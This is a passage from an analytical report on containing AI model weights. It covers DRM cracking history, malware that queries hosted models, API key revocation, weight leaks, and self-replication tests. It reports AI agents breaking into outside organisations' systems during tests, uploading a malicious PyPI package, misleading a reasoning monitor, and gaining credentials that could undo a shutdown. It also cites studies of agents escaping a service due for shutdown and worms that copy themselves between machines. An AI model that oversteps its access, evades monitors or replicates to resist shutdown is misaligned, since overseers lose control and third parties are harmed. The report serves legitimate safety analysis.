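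Gaasedelen's attack disturbs the chip's power supply at two moments during start-up. Each disturbance works about 1% of the time, so both work in about one attempt in 10,000. Finding the right settings took millions of runs on custom equipment. The attack gives complete control of the console, including access to its encrypted software, and Microsoft can't repair the code in existing chips. However, TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the method as limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use, and TechSpot points out that newer consoles have largely replaced the machine.

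The Xbox One is the best evidence that a chip can protect its secrets for years in the hands of its attackers, though it doesn't prove that the chip could have resisted every attacker for 12 years. From 2016 Microsoft let owners run homemade programs in a special mode, and most of the console's games also came out on PC, where they were easier to copy. Both gave skilled hobbyists less reason to spend years attacking the hardware. The console's security processor also had a much simpler job than a data-centre processor, which has to run customers' software.

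### Denuvo

Denuvo, which protects PC games, is a modern version of binding software to a machine. It fingerprints the computer's hardware, limits the number of activations and contacts a server from time to time. It also rewrites parts of the game so that the checks are hard to find and remove. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how its resistance has changed:

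| Period | How long protected games lasted |
|---|---|
| 2014 launch | About a month |
| From 2016 | About a year and a half without a crack |
| 2017 | Often cracked on release day |
| 2018 | Weeks or months per game |
| 2019 | A full crack of the current version |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games uncracked, the rest cracked well after release |
| From late 2025 | Bypassed on release day, sometimes earlier |

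The long quiet period reflects the small number of attackers as much as the strength of the lock. Tom's Hardware reports that apparently only two people were trying to crack Denuvo between 2020 and 2025. In December 2025, a group called MKDev demonstrated a method that installed a layer of software beneath Windows to give false answers to a game's checks, instead of removing them. The method exploits the weakness described in the section on theory, which is that a program learns about its surroundings only through the machine it runs on, and the machine's owner controls that machine.

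Others soon applied the method widely. A bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared about an hour after the game's release. By late April 2026, The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game* reported that only virtual-reality games had not been bypassed, and that *Pragmata* had been available before its official launch. The early bypasses required users to turn off most of Windows' security features and give an anonymous group's software control of their computers, which deterred some people.

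Irdeto, Denuvo's owner, promised a countermeasure. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* described the company's likely goal as a return to weeks or months without a crack. A cracker known as voices38 kept removing Denuvo from games in the traditional way, and released five cracked games on one day in September 2026.

Denuvo then sued voices38 that month over 26 games. In *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, Van der Sar believes this was the company's first case against a cracker in a US court. Two weeks later, a group known for the new bypasses reportedly shut down. A member had cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026).

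The lawsuit has had less effect on voices38, the cracker it targets. In November, Denuvo told the court that its demands to Discord, Reddit and Valve had not produced a name or address. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that voices38 had released another crack a few days earlier.

### When a delay is enough

Nearly every DRM system in this section has failed to prevent copying permanently. But game publishers earn most of a big game's revenue around its release, so they usually want only to delay copying, and a lock that holds for a few months may be enough.

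William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue games lose when their copy protection is cracked. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that he studied 86 Denuvo games sold on Steam between 2014 and 2022. A crack in the first week reduced revenue by about 20%, and a crack after six weeks reduced it by about 5%. If the protection lasted 12 weeks, the loss was close to zero, according to The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds*. For a game that would otherwise earn $100 million, a first-week crack would cost $20 million, and delaying the crack by six weeks would save $15 million of that.

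These are estimates, because Volckmann had to use player counts and user reviews in place of sales figures. The results would also be misleading if crackers had targeted the most popular games first, but heise online's *Games* reports that more expensive or better-reviewed games were not cracked faster than others. It adds that publishers could remove Denuvo after 12 weeks and lose very little revenue, and some do. By that 12-week standard, Denuvo succeeded more often than not until the end of 2025.

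Tom's Hardware lists several drawbacks of digital rights management for paying customers: limited activations, slower performance on weaker computers, and the risk that a game will stop working if its activation servers close. Denuvo denies that its software slows games down. Biddle and colleagues had predicted that a seller might earn more without a strict lock, because a protected song is less useful than a pirated one. A developer that leases AI models has more leverage over its customers than a music seller does, as long as nobody offers a comparable model without the lock.

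### How well the comparison fits AI weights

The biggest difference between DRM and host dependency is who gets the key. A DVD player has to work for anyone who buys it, without contacting the seller, so every buyer receives a key inside the player. A key broker can refuse to send the key to a machine it doesn't recognise, so somebody who has only the encrypted weights is much worse off than somebody with a DVD. Apart from CSS, which used short keys, none of the cases in this section depended on breaking a cipher. The attackers found a key, or they fooled or removed a check.

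The DRM record is therefore most informative about what happens after a hostile person gets an approved machine. If a developer runs its model only in its own guarded buildings, no hostile person should get one, and the model is closer to the industrial secrets that Biddle and colleagues set aside. If the developer leases the model to customers on their own premises, the record applies almost directly. A hundred customers are far fewer than the millions who own a console, but one of them may have bought access in order to attack the model.

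This record overstates how well similar locks would protect a frontier AI model, which is a more valuable target. Most of the people who broke these locks were hobbyists or small groups, and for years two of them made up nearly all of Denuvo's opposition. A state that wanted a frontier model could employ hundreds of specialists, so the 12 years that the Xbox One lasted are a poor guide to how long an AI chip would last against an intelligence service.

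On the other hand, a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, whereas hobbyists publish their results. The darknet argument depends on copies spreading, which is less likely when the holder benefits from not sharing. Secrecy would limit how many people could use the model, but it would not reduce the risk from the state itself. The first break of a model lock also might not become public for years.

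File size used to protect films from copying. When Biddle and colleagues wrote, most people still used 56-kilobit modems, which took almost ten minutes to download a 4-megabyte song and about eight days to download a full DVD. A 140-gigabyte model now takes about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit connection, about as long as two songs took then. A model's size still makes it harder to run and harder to copy out of a data centre that limits outgoing data. Biddle and colleagues list widespread playback devices among a darknet's requirements. The equivalent for a frontier model is accelerators that can hold it, which few people own. Many more can rent them, though a cloud company might notice what they were running.

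AI developers have an advantage over film studios, because ordinary use of a model doesn't give away the weights that a lock would protect. A film has to appear on a screen, and anyone who records the screen has the film, however well the player protects its keys. Biddle and colleagues put the price of a suitable video-capture card at about $100. A model's answers don't include its weights, just as a recording of someone playing a game doesn't include a playable copy. Distillation can use the answers to train an imitation, but the imitation is normally less capable.

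Changing the keys helps least when the protected material stays the same. Pay-television companies change their keys every few seconds, according to Biddle and colleagues, so yesterday's key cannot unlock tonight's match. Blu-ray's designers could prevent a stolen key from unlocking new discs, but not old ones. A stolen file of weights is like an old disc, because better keys and chips protect only the developer's next model.

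Whether a delay is enough depends on what the developer fears. A company worried about competitors is in a similar position to a games publisher. If open-weight models are three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, a lock that lasts six months protects most of the commercial advantage. A delay could also help against a model that is good at breaking into computers, because software makers could use the time to fix flaws, provided someone noticed the theft. But a model that can help someone build a weapon will be just as capable after the lock breaks. A single escaped copy of such a model may also do unacceptable harm, whereas a publisher can make up for one early crack with sales of other games.

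A developer who relies on delay also needs to know roughly how long it will last, and nobody could have predicted that for Denuvo. Most games released in 2025 stayed uncracked for months, but a year later a new technique had cut that time to hours for both old and new titles.

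## Cases of agents that rely on hosted models, and of leaked models

Digital rights management usually failed because customers held both the protected file and its key, which was hidden in a device. A developer that offers a model only as an online service gives customers neither the model file nor a key. Hosting a model this way is the only form of host dependency in everyday use. Since 2025, security researchers and AI developers have described malware and AI agents that depended on a company's hosted model. Several developers have also lost control of their models' weights, and those cases show how quickly outsiders can use a copy.

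### How a provider can stop an agent

An agent that uses a hosted model works in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns the next action, such as a command to run. The scaffolding carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends a new request. The weights stay on the provider's machines, so the user has even less of the model than with the split models described earlier.

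Each request includes an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer's account. The key only gives access to a service, unlike an encryption key. If the provider cancels the key, the next request gets an error message instead of an action.

A long task gives the provider many chances to stop an agent by refusing a request. Anthropic reports that in one of the 2026 incidents described below, the model discovered an outside company's system at its 1,816th action. Refusing any earlier request would have ended the run before the model reached that company.

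A refusal doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Cutting off the model during that hour would have stopped it from using the passwords the package collected, but the package would have stayed online until PyPI's security systems removed it.

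### Malware that calls hosted models

Some malware now gets instructions from a language model while it runs. The best-documented example is PROMPTSTEAL, also known as LameHug, which a Russian government-backed group used against Ukraine in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes this as Google's first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL queried a model hosted by Hugging Face for commands to collect documents and system information, and ran whatever commands the model returned.

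*Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, by the security research team SentinelLABS, counted 284 different Hugging Face keys across the samples of PROMPTSTEAL. The keys had appeared in a collection of leaked credentials in 2023, about two years before anyone discovered the malware. Spare keys make it harder for a provider to disable malware by cancelling suspicious accounts one at a time. If the provider had an independent 99% chance of catching each of 284 keys, at least one would survive 94% of the time. But anyone who captures a sample can extract all the keys in it and report them together, so spare keys help the attacker much less once researchers have the malware.

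SentinelLABS says that such malware "could cease to operate" if a provider revoked its key, and calls it brittle for that reason. Neither SentinelLABS nor Google reports that this happened to PROMPTSTEAL. The authors of other malware have reduced their dependence on any one key or model in different ways:

| Malware | Source of the model | What makes it harder to cut off |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Hugging Face | Many keys, probably stolen |
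| PROMPTFLUX | Google's Gemini | It requests the latest version, so it survives the retirement of older ones |
| PROMPTSPY | Google's Gemini | Its operators can replace the keys remotely |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer | It needs no key of its own |

Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. The PROMPTFLUX case is weak evidence for revocation because the program was still experimental and couldn't yet break into a network. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that can operate a victim's phone, is a harder test. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes from PROMPTSPY's replaceable keys that the developers expected defenders to block those keys. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store, but doesn't report how many infected phones lost access to the model or whether the operators returned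 with new keys.

Ordinary product changes can also disable malware. SentinelLABS found a program called MalTerminal that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware on demand. It called a web address that OpenAI had deprecated in November 2023, so it would probably need rewriting to work today. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

PROMPTSTEAL relied on Hugging Face partly for convenience, since the model it used has published weights. A group that lost its Hugging Face keys could run the same model on its own server. In Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), a member of Google's team said they were closely watching this reliance on an open model.

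### Stolen keys and resold access

Revocation works only if the provider knows which account to cut off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a stolen key lets criminals run attacks at the owner's expense and makes the activity appear to come from the owner. In one case, members of an extortion group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The thieves had taken the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic.

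Some criminals buy access instead of stealing it. Anthropic describes resellers who feed new stolen keys into their services as the old ones run out. Google reports that groups linked to China have used, or tried to use, software that pools accounts from several AI companies or opens new ones automatically. Banning one account therefore achieves little. Google suggests that providers look for network traffic typical of these intermediaries, because finding it could expose many accounts at once.

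Switching to another company's model can also be easy. One group sold what it called cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. If an intermediary can replace the model without changing the customer's software, an attacker whose account is banned can do the same. The replacement may be less capable, which matters more for difficult attacks than for writing simple commands.

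Still, a stolen key gives a thief much less than stolen weights would. One Russian-speaking criminal took several providers' keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. The stolen keys gave access only to the services their owners could use, and they stopped working once somebody cancelled them.

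### Noticing that an agent has to be stopped

In 2026 several AI models entered real organisations' systems during security tests, although people could have stopped them at any time. Anthropic has published four such incidents involving Claude. It says Claude did not copy itself elsewhere in the first three it reported, so the company kept control of the model while its commands affected other people's computers.

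The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice computer and find hidden text. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to the security company Irregular, was mistakenly connected to the internet. The four incidents involved four Claude models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

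Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began a full review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It found three incidents the next day. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing. The fourth incident was not discovered until August because the first search had missed some transcripts.

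The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests, but found it sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project using fake identities. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It noticed the problem when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

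| Case | Activity began | Someone noticed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | The run had ended months earlier |
| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July | April | July 24 | The run had ended months earlier |
| OpenAI's internal tests | By late May | Late May, and again on June 27 | OpenAI let the test continue |
| AISI's tests | July 25 | July 28 | AISI ended every run within an hour |

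AISI took three days to notice the activity and one hour to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on June 27 about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on duty decided that the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner.

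The models did not reliably stop on their own. An internal Anthropic model ended its attack when it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it many times from that point, it stopped in only about 5% of the reruns. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, starting when it found that its target was unavailable. It had no way to quit, and it went on to break into other organisations' systems. A monitor that ended the run when the model asked to quit could have prevented those break-ins.

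Anthropic has since tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One new monitor reliably blocked attempts to leave a test environment. Another, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. These results may overstate how well the new monitors work, since Anthropic built them after learning what had gone wrong.

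An off switch also has to stay out of the agent's reach. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. In a separate run, another model found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the tests, not to avoid shutdown. But an agent with such access might be able to restore an account that someone had just cancelled. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep API keys out of the agent's environment.

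### What revocation costs legitimate users

Cancelling a stolen key also cuts off the customer's own software until the customer installs a new key. The customer will usually accept this because the theft can be expensive. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that stolen model access has left victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent bills, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says a business can run up a $100,000 bill in minutes.

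The harm is harder to justify when the suspicion is wrong. SentinelLABS searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 that contained keys to AI companies' services. Almost all were harmless, and many were programs in which a developer had left a key by mistake. A provider might still sensibly cancel those keys, since thieves also search for them, but it would be wrong to ban their owners as attackers.

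Automatic filters involve the same trade-off. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack exercise. The filters would therefore have blocked the legitimate test as well, and Anthropic leaves them off during such tests because they flag so much.

Stopping a whole model affects everyone who uses it. Later the same day, AISI disabled all its users' access to the models it had been testing, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, and OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model. These organisations were mostly interrupting their own work. Suspending a popular public model would disrupt every business whose software calls it, so a provider would probably want much stronger evidence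 first.

Providers can limit disruption by refusing service more narrowly. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a single action before the scaffolding carries it out, ends that task and alerts a person. Other tasks and customers can continue. A false alarm then interrupts one run instead of a whole account, which makes it more practical to act on weak evidence.

### Three leaks of model weights

Once a model's weights leak, people can run it on their own hardware, and the developer can no longer stop them by refusing requests. NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and pictures, launched an image model on October 3, 2022. Three days later someone broke into its code repositories, and the weights and source code were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. The model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Hobbyists adapted the free software they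 already used for Stable Diffusion and had the leaked model running within days.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. Meta had already published the necessary code, so the main obstacle to running the models was hardware. On March 10, Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. It stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which reduced the model from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5.

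In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Within days, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. Mistral had based the model on Meta's Llama 2. The uploaded files were in the format that the llama.cpp software uses, so people could run them as soon as they downloaded them. The copy contained a watermark, but this didn't prevent people from running it.

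Missing proprietary software did not seriously delay anyone in these three cases. But all three models closely resembled designs for which public software existed, and two of them leaked with code or in a ready-to-use format. A frontier model with an unpublished design could take more work to run. No public leak has shown how long that would delay a skilled team.

Two of the leaks seem to have come from people the developer had allowed to have the weights, so encrypting the developer's own storage would not have prevented them. The developer would have had to keep the weights unreadable on the recipients' machines, as the leasing systems described earlier try to do. That was hardly practical when LLaMA leaked in 2023, since OpenAI said as late as May 2024 that confidential computing for GPUs had only just reached the market. Encrypted storage would have been more useful against the NovelAI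 leak, provided that the intruder could not also have reached the key.

### Cases that nobody noticed

Public reports mostly cover cases that someone detected or that a thief chose to reveal. All three leaks became known because someone published the weights, and a state that stole a model would probably not do that. The leaks are therefore good evidence of how quickly people start using a public copy, but they provide only a minimum estimate of how often developers lose their weights.

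Providers have a better record of what hosted models do, because every request passes through their machines. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Such a search provides much stronger evidence than waiting for victims to complain, though this one covered only one company's internal use and relied on an AI reviewer. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it judged that the models had been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence.

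SentinelLABS searched for malware by looking for files with API keys and prompts built into them. Malware that receives its keys later, or whose operators run their own model, is harder to find this way and also harder for a provider to cut off. The known examples therefore probably make malware that uses AI models look more dependent on AI companies, and easier to stop by revoking keys, than it is.

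## Tests of what AI systems can do outside their host

If an agent runs its own copy of a model, a provider cannot stop it by closing an account. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether agents can set up such copies on new machines without human help, an ability researchers call self-replication. In the tests whose designs are public, the agents worked with models whose weights anyone can read. These results are therefore evidence about what happens after unencrypted weights leave their host, and they do not cover systems whose weights are encrypted.

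### From separate skills to a threatened service

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks test whether a model can obtain resources, exfiltrate weights, start a copy on new computers and keep it running there. The team tested five frontier models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the tasks.

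Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best reported result, with a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would pass it. RepliBench also scored each task separately, but a model with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps would finish the whole job only about a third of the time. Unlocking encrypted weights is not among the four skills it tested.

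According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models' success rate on its simplified replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* gives obtaining computing power and passing identity checks as examples of such tasks. AISI keeps the details of its riskiest tests secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them involved encrypted weights.

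In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested what agents do when threatened with shutdown. The instructions told each agent that it was running as a service on a cluster (a group of computers managed as one) and had to keep that service available, but did not mention copying. An automatic process then kept removing parts of the service. Adding more copies to the same service only delayed the shutdown, so to keep running, the agent had to start a separate service that the process would not remove.

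Of the 21 model variants tested, 14 never escaped the service that was due to be shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, escaping in 70% of runs, but in only 40% with extended reasoning. Qwen-2.5-72B launched extra copies in 80% of runs, but always inside that service. Gemini 2.5 Flash launched copies in every run, often far too many, and escaped in only 20%. All the variants date from May 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

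The copies never left the cluster, which matters more for host dependency. A key broker that approved the cluster's machines would have released the key to the new service too. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o couldn't have copied their own weights, because those stay on their developers' servers. They copied only the agent software, as in case (c), and every copy still depended on the hosted model. The other variants were mostly open-weight models, which have no secret weights to protect.

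### Agents that break into the next machine

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence at once. An agent on one machine had to break into a second one through a flaw in a web application, install a model and the agent software there, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The team, from Palisade Research, ran more than 1,000 experiments, including these:

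| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

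These figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all its runs. The two 33% results come from few runs, and either true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 50%, so they are weak evidence that a small open-weight model has caught up with GPT-5.4. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance.

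In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and each new copy attacked the next machine, first in Finland and then in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no monitoring or other defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. Each also had GPUs large enough for the model, and the prompt named the target. Air and colleagues expect that finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would be the main obstacle on the real internet.

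All the weights in this experiment were plaintext and already public. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so the 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how well it can install another model, not whether it can escape. In some runs, agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it, although nobody had suggested this. To test host dependency with this design, the researchers would have to encrypt the weights and add a broker that withholds the key from the second machine.

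A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm built around an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines set up with common security flaws. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network.

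The worm used no company's service, so there was no account to revoke. But infected machines without a GPU depended on infected machines with one to run the model, so defenders could have cut them off from it by finding and disconnecting the GPU machines. The weights were again in plaintext. The team left out features that would have hidden the worm and has not published the code.

The newest tests use much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran an open-weight model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the speed of this setup as 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

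In a separate test on eight emulated Android devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. The team had left a passwordless connection open on the devices, so Saxton reports the result as an upper bound. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

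An AI system that copied itself onto smart devices would be hard to switch off but also slow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that each copy might take a day or more. Two million infected devices would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 GPUs. Internet providers could also notice large files moving between household devices that don't normally communicate.

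The risk depends on whether an AI system would try to leave its host as well as whether it could. By December 2025, AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Claude 3 Opus took steps to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents about plans to retrain it for harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% in the control condition. People can also launch self-replicating agents deliberately, in which case it matters less whether the model would try unprompted.

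Developers have reduced the role of replication in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer uses it as a trigger for its third level of safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. The companies therefore have less reason to test for it before each release.

### Continuing on a different model

An agent that loses its model may be able to continue with an open-weight one, as in case (d). How much capability it loses depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In December 2025, AISI used outside data to estimate the gap at four to eight months, which overlaps with the estimate of three to six months given earlier for agent tasks.

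The gap looks similar in late 2026, at least in hacking. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August that a US government centre assessed as the most capable so far. On a benchmark of flaws in web browsers, it produced working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months earlier, in April. Anthropic has released stronger models since, and GLM-5.3 may trail Mythos Preview at other skills.

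Air and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind the best one can handle tasks half as long, and a model eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long. This gap could stop an agent that needs weeks of careful work inside a well-defended network, but it would make little difference to one that sends fraudulent emails.

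Whether the same system has survived depends on what counts as the system. An agent's instructions, notes, passwords and unfinished work are ordinary files that another model can use. The first model's abilities, habits and any aims it picked up in training are in its weights, which stay behind. A criminal who moves an agent to another model has kept the operation going and can harm more people with it. A developer who was worried about the first model's aims could still fairly say that the model was contained.

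An AI system acting to preserve its own aims might have little reason to hand over to a model that didn't share them, unless it expected that model to follow written instructions well enough. No test has examined this choice directly.

The Palisade experiment gives a rough idea of how much performance drops after a handover to another model. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, but the model it installed, Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded in only 19% when it ran the agent itself. The two used different agent software, so the difference isn't due to the models alone. Qwen3.5-122B also refused in 62% of attempts, compared with 10% for Opus 4.6. Air and colleagues found these refusals inconsistent, and the holder of an open-weight model can retrain it to remove them.

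Distillation is a second way for capability to spread without the weights. Outsiders can train another model on a stronger model's answers even if the lock on that model's weights works perfectly. The provider's main defence is to detect customers who collect answers on a large scale, which doesn't depend on where the model runs.

Air and colleagues mention that an escaping AI system might use distillation to continue on cheaper hardware, but they didn't test this. The system would have to collect the hosted model's answers before anyone cut it off, then find enough computing power to train a new model on them. Companies with data centres can do this much more easily, and if they publish the resulting model, every agent that loses access to a hosted model has a better substitute. The fifth premise of the containment argument, that no other model would serve nearly as well, therefore depends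 partly on how well developers prevent distillation.

### The hardware a stolen model needs

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a system in which governments gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. This could stop anyone from training a dangerous new model. But if the weights of such a model leaked, Barnett thinks it very likely that someone could run them on a cluster too small for governments to be monitoring.

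The size of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, supports this. The memory figures below come from *GLM-5.2*, a guide by Unsloth, which makes software for compressing and running models. The last column divides them by an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Version of GLM-5.2 | Memory needed | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | At least 1,510 GB | 19 |
| 8 bits per weight | 810 GB | 11 |
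| 4 bits per weight | 372 to 475 GB | 5 or 6 |
| 2 bits per weight | 245 GB | 4 |

Unsloth calls its better 4-bit versions generally lossless. The 2-bit version is noticeably less accurate but fits on a desktop Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, renting six would cost about $11,000 to $17,000 a month, which many companies or a successful criminal group could afford.

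These are minimum figures for one open-weight model. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and running thousands of agents at once would take many more chips. Developers of closed frontier models generally don't publish their sizes, so a stolen one could be several times larger, but even then it would need only dozens of GPUs. Hardware requirements are therefore a real barrier for an AI system that has to break into machines to run on them, but only a small one for a state.

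Barnett's argument assumes that whoever has the weights can read them. If the weights were encrypted, a thief would need the key as well as the GPUs. But Barnett also gives reasons to doubt that the encrypted copy would be the only one. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves more copies along the way, and nobody has found a way to prove to outsiders that every copy is gone. A developer could also get weights out of its own secure hardware much more easily than an outside thief could.

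Under one of Barnett's proposals, governments could require new AI chips to prove their location before they work. Unlike encrypting the weights, this could stop even an unencrypted copy from running in the wrong place. It would not affect chips already sold, and a thief needs only a few of those. Someone with physical possession of a chip could also try to defeat the location check.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

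The locks described in earlier sections depend on software in the key broker, the serving program and the firmware, and AI systems have become good at finding software flaws. The *SoK* survey reports that by November 2026, agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. Earlier that year, AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. A key broker that passed a careful human review in 2024 may contain flaws that an agent could now find with little effort.

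The usual reply is that defenders can use the same tools. A developer can search its own broker for flaws before anyone else sees the code. AI can also help repair them. Liu and colleagues report that setting AI attackers against AI defenders in repeated rounds raised the success rate of repairs by more than 30%. But in one test in the survey, an AI judge's verdicts on patches matched a careful human reading in only 85% of cases, so a developer would need further checks before trusting a patch to protect a key.

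A patch also has to reach the machines. The experimental worm used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. Guan and colleagues warn that such a worm could act within days, faster than many organisations install updates. Processor firmware updates can take months to reach customers, as the response to the Mior attack showed. A key broker can refuse to give the key to unpatched machines, but this doesn't help if a machine already has it.

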